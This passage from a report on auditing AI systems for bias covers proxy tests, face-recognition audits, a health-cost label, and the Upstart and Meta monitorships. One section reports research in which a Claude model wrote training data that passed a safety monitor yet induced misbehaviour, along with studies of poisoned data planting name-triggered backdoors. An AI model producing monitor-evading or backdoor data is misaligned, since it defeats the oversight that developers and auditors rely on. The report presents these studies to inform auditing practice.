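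A shortage of women in the data doesn't fully explain the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, the company had hired 10% of each, and the model learned to predict who got hired. The word "women's" would not help predict hiring, so the model would not learn to penalise it, although its predictions for women would be less precise. A penalty would appear if the company had hired women at a lower rate, or if the model favoured people who resembled past applicants. Dastin's account is compatible with either explanation. Adding more women's résumés would help in the second case, but would not correct biased hiring decisions in the first.

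Words such as "captured" can act as proxies, features that carry information about a protected trait. To look for proxies, an auditor removes the trait from the data, trains a separate model to predict it from the remaining data, and tests that model on people who were not in its training data. The usual measure of success is balanced accuracy, which for gender is the average of the percentage of men and the percentage of women classified correctly. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always predicted "man" would score 90% on a dataset that was 90% male. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

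Weak proxies for gender can combine into a stronger one. Suppose a word appears on 30% of men's résumés and 20% of women's. Guessing "man" whenever it appears gives a balanced accuracy of only 55%. With 50 such words that occur independently, counting how many appear on each résumé raises balanced accuracy to about 80%. Deleting the most suspicious word would barely change that figure, so an auditor has to repeat the test after each deletion.

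A successful prediction shows only that a model could sort people by sex. The auditor still has to check whether the proxies affect the model's scores and whether they are relevant to the job. The test also requires data on people's protected traits, and EU law restricts using such data to detect bias.

### Missing faces

A model may also perform poorly for a group because its training data includes too few people from that group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two sets of face photographs that researchers used as benchmarks, or standard tests of accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

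They then built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the photographs through three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

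| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

An unrepresentative benchmark can hide errors like these. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the parliamentarians. With the same error rate for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5.1%.

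The vendors did not describe their training data, so the audit could not establish that darker-skinned women were missing from it. Poor photographs could also have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African members, whose photographs had the most consistent pose and lighting, and found much the same pattern. In that group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

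*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three vendors had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's rate had halved but was still about 17%. The repeat audit added two vendors, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

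This was early evidence that re-auditing can show whether a vendor has improved, because both audits used the same photographs. It was weaker evidence that public criticism caused the improvement. Nobody had run the test on Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The auditors also couldn't tell how much the vendors had changed their data, their algorithms or both. A benchmark becomes less useful once vendors know what is in it, since they can tune their products to those cases. A continuous audit needs some fixed cases for comparison over time and some new ones that the vendor hasn't seen.

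### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A model can be biased even when its training data includes every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

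The program did not use race as an input. Its label was a patient's total medical costs over the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care over that year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care cost $1,801 less per year for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. More records of Black patients would only help the program predict their lower costs more precisely.

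To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same patients, with the same inputs and training method. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The researchers then examined the top 3% of scores among patients they had kept out of training.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
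|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The mix of people was identical each time, so the change of label caused the Black share to nearly double. The new label also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

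The manufacturer checked the finding on its own records of 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing sample, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias at the hospital, even though they reviewed many of the patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the program. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

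An auditor can check other labels in a similar way by finding an independent measure of whatever the label is supposed to represent. Let Y be the label, H the independent measure and A the person's group, and let E mean the average. The label passes if

E(H | Y = y, A = a) = E(H | Y = y, A = b), for every value y.

In hiring, Y might be a manager's rating and H a grade from assessors who see the work without knowing who did it. The independent measure can also be flawed. A count of diagnosed conditions misses people who never see a doctor, so it may also understate illness among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, and Black patients were less healthy by those measures too.

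### Annotators and their disagreements

Some labels are opinions. For example, companies pay annotators to judge whether a comment is abusive or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use the second kind of judgement, called preference data, to train language models to give answers that people like.

Suppose one group of annotators marks 12% of comments in African-American English as abusive and another group only 7% of the same comments, while both mark 6% of all other comments. If the first group does 80% of the labelling, the dataset will label 11% of the comments in African-American English as abusive. The two groups could still agree on 95% of those comments, so a high rate of agreement would not rule out such a difference. An auditor can find it only by giving the same items to both groups, and only if the dataset keeps each person's judgement instead of the majority vote.

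The disagreement doesn't show which group is right. An auditor can test annotators more directly by showing them items that differ only in a name or a dialect, as in a correspondence audit. For preference data, the auditor changes the name or dialect in the question or in both answers and checks whether the annotator's choice switches. The same test works when a language model supplies the preferences.

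### Datasheets and collections too large to read

These checks are much easier when the people who made a dataset have documented it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Their questions cover each stage, from why the data were collected to how the dataset is maintained. If the data concern people, the creators should say which subpopulations they identified, how they identified them and how large each one is. They should also say whether they observed the information directly, relied on what people reported or inferred it, and whether they kept the raw data. An auditor who suspects a bad label needs the raw data to construct a better one.

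*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats datasheets as the existing standard and would add only a few questions about security. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They want people to write datasheets by hand so that they think about what they are collecting, and they ask for an updated datasheet with each new version. Updating by hand is reasonable for a dataset that changes once a year, but very demanding for one that changes every day.

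Nobody can read a web-scale collection, so developers use software to select its contents, and the software's errors become gaps in the data. MegaFace, for example, contains a million images that a face-detection program picked from a much larger Flickr collection. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that any systematic error in a face detector will affect who appears in such a benchmark. They also cite an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Similarly, a word filter meant to remove pornography from text may also remove pages where gay people discuss their lives, so an auditor should compare what the filter discards for different groups.

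Random samples work well for estimating common features of a large collection. With a sample of 10,000 documents, an auditor can estimate a share of 5% to within about half a percentage point. But random samples can easily miss rare documents, and a few of these can have a large effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, who used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The amount of clean data made no difference. If a collection of 100 million documents contained those 250, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them almost four times in five.

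Removing all offensive text from pre-training data, the text a language model learns from first, may not be the best remedy for bias either. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that more toxic text in pre-training can make toxicity less entangled with a model's other features. That might make toxicity easier to suppress later.

### Checking a system's own logs

Developers often fine-tune a deployed system by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which may come from its own logs. The auditor can then treat each batch of logs as a new dataset and check, before training begins, each group's share of the records, its rate of favourable labels and how well the other features predict group membership. To make this a continuous audit, the organisation has to set limits in advance and hold back any batch that exceeds them. Bilionis and colleagues found that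 retraining on only the latest records widened disparities, which is a good reason to check the whole training set as well as the newest batch.

Each record should show which version of the system was in use and whether a person made the decision independently. Otherwise the system's past recommendations can become training labels and start a feedback loop. To learn about the people the system rejected, an employer can review a random sample of them, and a lender can approve a random sample.

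Suppose a hiring tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women in a month. The employer sends a random 5% of the rejected applicants, 35 men and 38 women, to recruiters who don't see the tool's decisions. If the recruiters would have passed three of the men and eight of the women, the employer can multiply by 20 and estimate that the tool wrongly rejected 60 men and 160 women. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one month in seven. An employer that fine-tunes the tool every month can't combine results from several months, so it needs a larger monthly sample. The recruiters may also be biased, so the auditor should check some of their judgements against how applicants later perform at work.

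### Tracing a decision back to its examples

When a system rejects someone, an auditor may want to know which training examples contributed to the decision. Let f_D(x) be the score that applicant x receives from a model trained on dataset D. The influence of a training example z on that score is

f_D(x) − f_(D without z)(x),

or how much the score would change if the developers had left z out. Retraining a large model once for every example would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore estimate the change from gradients, which measure how the model's errors respond to small changes in its parameters.

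These estimates can help an auditor find mislabelled records, or a set of past rejections by one manager that lowers the scores of later applicants. The auditor can confirm the suspicion by removing the whole set and retraining. But if a thousand nearly identical records together determine the result, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears unimportant. Tracing also cannot find people who are missing from the data. In the hospital case, it would have led the auditor to accurate records of medical costs, without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

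### Data that passes screening

Screening examples or batches separately can miss harmful data that look harmless on their own, as two studies from late 2026 found. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misbehave. The Claude model succeeded when it had access to the monitor and enough attempts.

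Clarke and colleagues showed that the effect of a batch of training data can depend on what else is in the training set. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction for requests that did not mention Michael. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The proposed explanation is that the ordinary lists let the model connect German with the name instead of with lists of numbers.

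This is a problem for anyone who audits synthetic data, which one model writes and another learns from. A reader could inspect every list and find nothing wrong, so the auditor also needs to know which model wrote each example and what instructions it had. Tracing the effect is also harder because removing either set of lists removes it, so there is no obvious way to divide responsibility between them.

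Neither study was about discrimination. Both used small models and data that the researchers had designed or selected for the purpose, so they do not show that ordinary hiring or lending records combine in this way. But the trigger in the German experiment was a first name, and correspondence audits use first names as cues to race and sex. A model could in principle learn to treat some names differently even if its training data contained no visible prejudice.

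Data checks are still worth doing, because an audit of decisions alone would have shown the hospital a disparity without revealing that the cost label had caused it. But a model may be biased even if every batch of its training data passed screening. An auditor therefore has to test the trained model with names and other cues to group membership, and repeat the test after every round of training, even if all the new data passed.

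## Independent monitors at Upstart and Meta, 2019 to 2026

Upstart, an American online lending platform, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both had outsiders audit their systems for bias repeatedly over several years. At Upstart, a law firm tested the lending model and searched for a fairer one. At Meta, a consultancy checked every four months whether housing advertisements had reached men, women and different racial groups in roughly the right proportions. Both monitors published their methods, which is rare.

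US law generally forbids lenders from asking applicants their race, except on mortgage applications, and Meta does not store its users' race. Both audits therefore had to rely on estimates of race, and the estimation method affects every racial disparity they reported.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with how often people with a given surname belong to each racial group, then adjusts those figures for where the person lives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted it for checking lenders. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the procedure. If S is the surname, G the neighbourhood and r a racial group, the estimate is

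P(r | S, G) = P(r | S) × P(G | r) / Σ P(r′ | S) × P(G | r′), summed over all groups r′.

P(r | S) comes from a census list of surnames. P(G | r) is the share of group r's adults nationwide who live in neighbourhood G.

Suppose an applicant is called Smith. In the census list, 73% of Smiths are white. Suppose also that 22% are Black and 5% belong to other groups, and that the country has 150 million white adults, 30 million Black adults and 60 million others. The applicant's neighbourhood has 300 white adults, 600 Black adults and 120 others. It is therefore home to 2 of every million white adults in the country, 20 of every million Black adults and 2 of every million others.

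| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Smiths | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Adults per million who live here | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Product | 1.46 | 4.40 | 0.10 |
| Product divided by the total, 5.96 | 24% | 74% | 2% |

Most people with this name are white, but adding the address makes the applicant probably Black. About one in four people with this name and neighbourhood would still be white, and there is no way to identify them from the calculation. Marc Elliott, who introduced the method with colleagues in 2009, says he designed it to compare large groups and that guessing one person's race is much harder, according to Auto Finance News.

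The method has several known sources of error. The surname list leaves out about 10% of the population, and the CFPB dropped applicants whose names were not on it. The formula treats surname and neighbourhood as unrelated within a racial group, an assumption that fails wherever families of one origin settle together. It also describes the general population rather than loan applicants. When the CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants whose race it knew, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

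### How the estimate changes the gap

An auditor can turn these probabilities into approval rates by setting a cut-off, for example by counting everyone who is at least 50% likely to be Black as Black. Another method is to use the full probabilities, so that a person who is 80% likely to be Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) explains why either method can give the wrong answer even if the probabilities are accurate.

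Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from a neighbourhood where each has an 80% chance of being Black, and 1,000 from another where each has a 20% chance. All the applicants are either Black or white. In the first scenario, the lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants in both neighbourhoods. In the second, it approves 40% of applicants in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 60% in the mostly white one, regardless of race. The table gives the impact ratio that each method would produce.

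| Method | Race matters, address does not | Address matters, race does not |
|---|---|---|
| True impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 50% cut-off | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Full probabilities | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Regression on the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the cut-off puts 200 white people in the "Black" group and 200 Black people in the "white" group, which makes the two approval rates look closer than they are. Using full probabilities makes them look closer still. The true ratio is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but both methods give a ratio above it. In the second case, full probabilities give the exact disparity, and the cut-off exaggerates it by treating everyone in a neighbourhood as the same race.

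Regression finds the two approval rates that best explain how approvals vary with the probabilities. Fisher and colleagues recommend it, and it gives the right answer in the first case. It gives a badly wrong answer in the second because it assumes that surname and address affect approval only through race. When the neighbourhood itself affects approval, they suggest estimating race from the surname alone, though this makes the result noisier. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their approach cut the typical error in the Black–white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Part of that improvement came from better starting probabilities. All three researchers work for Stratyfy, a company in the lending business.

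In practice, race and neighbourhood probably both matter, in which case full probabilities tend to understate the gap. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small-business loans that found a difference in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points using BISG with full probabilities, and 2.3 points using race estimated from photographs. Upstart's monitor used full probabilities, so its figures were more likely to understate disparities than to overstate them. Meta used a 50% cut-off, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Upstart's.

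### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving mostly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed the finding. In December 2020 Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm worked with a machine-learning company and a statistician.

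The monitor was to test whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether Upstart could use a less discriminatory model that predicted equally well. Under a 2020 letter from the CFPB, Upstart already had to notify the agency of significant changes to the model and test it periodically for adverse impact.

Upstart changed the model before the monitor's tests began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average graduate income as the others. The monitor tested only the revised model, so nobody can tell from its results whether these changes helped.

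Relman Colfax's second of four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), describes how the model works. Machine learning first predicts the chance that a borrower will default or repay early. A pricing program then turns the prediction into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds the maximum at every eligible bank. The monitor assigned the same loan amount and term to all applicants from the first quarter of 2021, then compared the results.

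Upstart's monitor treated a gap in approvals as large enough to act on if it was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation among all applicants, and set the limit at 0.30. It chose 0.90 rather than 0.80 because a modeller can change a credit model and measure the effect quite precisely, whereas an employer can rarely do so with a hiring test.

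Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.90. Women also had lower approval rates than the comparison group, but their ratio was above 0.90, and Hispanic applicants were approved slightly more often than white applicants. No gap in interest rates exceeded the limit. The monitor repeated its analysis for the third quarter of 2021 and again found a gap for Black applicants. Upstart's own figures for early 2022 also showed a gap for Black applicants, and a smaller one for Hispanic applicants. The public reports leave out the exact ratios to protect confidential information.

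These findings did not prove unlawful discrimination, as the monitor said repeatedly. It chose not to adjust for credit scores or income, because doing so would assume that the model had to use them as it did. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities," in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart may well be right, but another model might still have reduced the gap.

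The monitor also checked for proxies and found no single input that worked mainly as a stand-in for race, sex or age. Some inputs predicted whether an applicant was 62 or older, as the length of a credit history naturally does. Upstart therefore caps the values of such inputs, and it followed the monitor's advice to tighten some of the caps. But machine-learning models combine inputs internally, and the monitor had no way to test those combinations.

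### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes in unusually concrete terms how to decide what to do about a disparity once an auditor has found it. A program tried many combinations of the model's inputs and settings, retrained the model each time, and recorded its accuracy and disparities. The monitor would reject an alternative model that created a new large disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk noticeably less accurately for some group.

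The 0.90 limit also allows alternatives that slightly lower one group's ratio. Suppose an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against lowering any group's ratio would exclude it, but the monitor's rule would allow it because 0.98 is well above 0.90.

Most alternative models were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where a higher score is worse.

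| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approvals of Black applicants | Smaller gap | Impact ratio at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have gained directly from either alternative, since it earns a fee on each loan. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the expected loss, and Upstart depends on their money. A serious weakness of the profit figures is that they were calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct, which tends to make any model with different predictions look worse. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 was the closest.

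The monitor decided that Model 2 was probably accurate enough and that Model 4 was not. Upstart tests accuracy by dividing its past loans into equal parts, training the model on all but one of them and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once. The error varies from part to part, and the monitor calculated that the average over five parts had a standard error of 10 points, so a fresh set of similar loans would probably give an average within 10 points of the first about two-thirds of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the model, and could therefore accept an alternative whose average fell within the same range.

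It also tried an older version of the comparison on later loans. A fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the standard one on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The fairer model did better in two of five subsets. This only weakly supports the monitor's view that small differences in testing may not last, because the researchers had chosen the fairer model's inputs using data that ran to 2021, so information from the test period had leaked into its design.

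### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart rejected this standard and instead compares two models by subtracting one model's error from the other's on each part of the data. The two methods can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 970, 985, 1,000, 1,015 and 1,030 on five parts, and the alternative has errors of 974, 990, 1,005, 1,019 and 1,036. The averages are 1,000 and 1,004.8. The standard error of the first average is about 10.6, so the monitor would treat the alternative as comparable. But the alternative's error is four to six points higher on every part, and the standard error of the average difference is only about 0.4. Upstart would conclude, correctly, that the alternative is less accurate on data like these.

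Upstart has the better test of whether a difference exists. The legal standard, however, is whether the alternative would serve the business reasonably well, and a real difference may be too small to matter. No court had said how large the difference must be to matter, and the federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

The monitor's range is not a very good measure of what matters either, because it shrinks as Upstart tests on more parts of the data. The monitor estimated that with 15 parts the range would be about five points, and Model 2 would only just fall within it. By simple arithmetic, Model 2 would fall outside the range with about 22 parts, although neither model had changed. The range would also be wider for a noisier model. A tolerance fixed in advance would avoid both problems, and Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already have one. For example,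 a lender that keeps using a model until its performance drops by 5% can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a racial disparity.

Upstart had replaced the model by the time the monitor finished. The monitor compared alternatives using applicants from early 2021, and its report came out in September 2022. It could no longer recommend Model 2, so it recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current model and on later ones. An auditor who needs a year and a half to evaluate a model can't certify one that changes more often than that, so the testing has to become part of the process for updating the model.

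Upstart accepted much of this. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), it now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives if any tested group's impact ratio is below 0.90. But Upstart kept its own standard of accuracy, and the two sides ended at an impasse. It also planned to use its newest search method mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, citing the cost of running it.

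Relman Colfax warned that a company will rarely adopt an alternative model if it must match the existing model's performance exactly, and that the company's testing may become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on a particular measure, so almost any change will score slightly worse on it. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but a joint announcement by the parties acknowledges that the monitor did not check this claim (Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*). After more than three years, the public record contains a good method for finding fairer models but does not confirm that Upstart ever used such a model.

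### Skewed advertising at Meta

Advertisers on Meta choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides which people in that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will click. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to separate the software's choices from the advertiser's by running pairs of ads aimed at the same people and comparing who saw each one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that delivery was skewed by sex and race even though the targeting was neutral.

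The Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* More importantly, Meta promised to change how its software delivers housing ads. It built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, and in January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for it, according to the department's announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

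The system measures impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. For each ad, let e_g be group g's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience received over the past 30 days. Let d_g be the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is

V = ½ Σ |e_g − d_g|, summed over all groups g.

Variance here means the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another to make the ad's audience match the eligible audience. If women account for half of the eligible impressions but receive 60% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit, either 10% or 5%.

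A variance of 10% can allow a large disparity. In the example, men saw the ad at two-thirds the rate of women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The 5% limit is closer to that rule, since a 55 to 45 split between two equal groups gives a ratio of 0.82. The limits protect small groups even less. If Black users account for 8% of eligible impressions and never see an ad, its variance by race can be only 8%, which is within the 10% limit.

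Meta corrects an ad's delivery while the ad is running. Each time it has a chance to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. If one group has received too small a share of a housing ad's views, the system raises the advertiser's bid for people likely to restore the balance, and it can lower the bid for others. The system receives a summary of each user's data but not the user's race or sex. This is continuous auditing in a fairly full sense, because the measurement triggers the correction within hours.

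### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta reported its coverage every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. The table compares two periods for ads with at least 300 impressions, using figures from the March and October 2024 editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

| Coverage | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
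|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and its results for race improved. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the first decimal place, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had prepared for each ad. It had no data on individual users, so the match doesn't show that the totals were right. To test how Meta produced them, Guidehouse created artificial data and checked what Meta's process did with it.

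That exercise led to several reservations. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of people, normally 6,000 for each ad. In late 2023 a fault made about a quarter of the samples smaller than requested. Guidehouse considered 385 people enough because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points. But one of the limits is also 5%, so an error of that size could easily move an ad across it. With 6,000 people, the margin is about 1.3 points. Guidehouse calculated how much the small samples could have inflated coverage and found that Meta would have met its targets anyway.

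Meta also adds random noise to its counts of impressions by race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. Noise usually makes an ad's variance look larger, which counts against Meta. But it can raise coverage if more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, or if many ads have few impressions. Guidehouse's October 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* rules out the first possibility for the summer of 2024 and considers Meta's handling of small counts reasonable. Imana and colleagues say Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it adds, but Guidehouse says the 2023 agreement defines the settings.

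The last reservation is that Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off for BISG as standard practice, which doesn't show that it is accurate. When Guidehouse moved the cut-off in the artificial data, both variance and coverage changed. If the estimates put some people in the wrong group, the groups will look more alike than they are, and the measured variance may be too low.

### Testing the system from outside

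Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help, by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because running real housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

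The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, then inferred race from region. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without it and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by sex was usually small even without it. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which is somewhat circular because it assumes that the system works. But they also checked what proportions of their chosen voters had accounts that Meta could match, and these were almost the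 same as the estimates.

With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost the advertiser 12% more. The hair-product ad normally went mainly to Black women. In four of its six pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared when the system was on. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", since the gap narrows without either group gaining. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences and may have faced different competition, so individual results are less reliable than the averages.

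The settlement does not discourage this, because it counts impressions rather than people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, its variance by sex is zero. Coverage has a similar weakness, since an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The researchers examined 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. Meta could in theory ignore that 19% and still meet a coverage target of 81%, though the researchers did not find that it does. Guidehouse's figures are mildly reassuring, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly better coverage than the whole set, but 1,000 impressions is still a very small campaign.

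To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, the researchers tried a simpler approach, splitting the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves, since the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them. The campaigns were small and ran in one state, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, but the results are still good evidence that Meta could make delivery fairer without passing so much of the cost on to advertisers.

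Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43–44% with the housing label and 60–65% with no label. The system seemed to change ad delivery much less where no court was enforcing a target. However, this comparison used only one kind of ad, and Meta had not published targets for job or credit ads to measure the results against.

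The government's complaint covered religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as race and sex, but the system measures only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that it also doesn't consider combinations of the two. An ad shown only to Black men and white women could be balanced by sex and by race even though no Black woman saw it.

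The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its page on the case in January 2025, and the newest of the five Guidehouse reports listed there covers ads from May to August 2024. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting its targets after August 2024, or what happened to the system once the oversight was due to end.

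## New York's annual hiring audits and what they missed, from 2021

The monitors at Upstart and Meta each followed one company for several years. New York City instead required a much simpler audit of every employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Employers need a new audit every year, which is still far less than continuous measurement. The law has made some information about hiring tools public, but the published audits leave out so much that a careful reader usually can't tell whether an employer's tool disadvantages anyone.

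### Which tools and which auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, category, ranking or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in 2023. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

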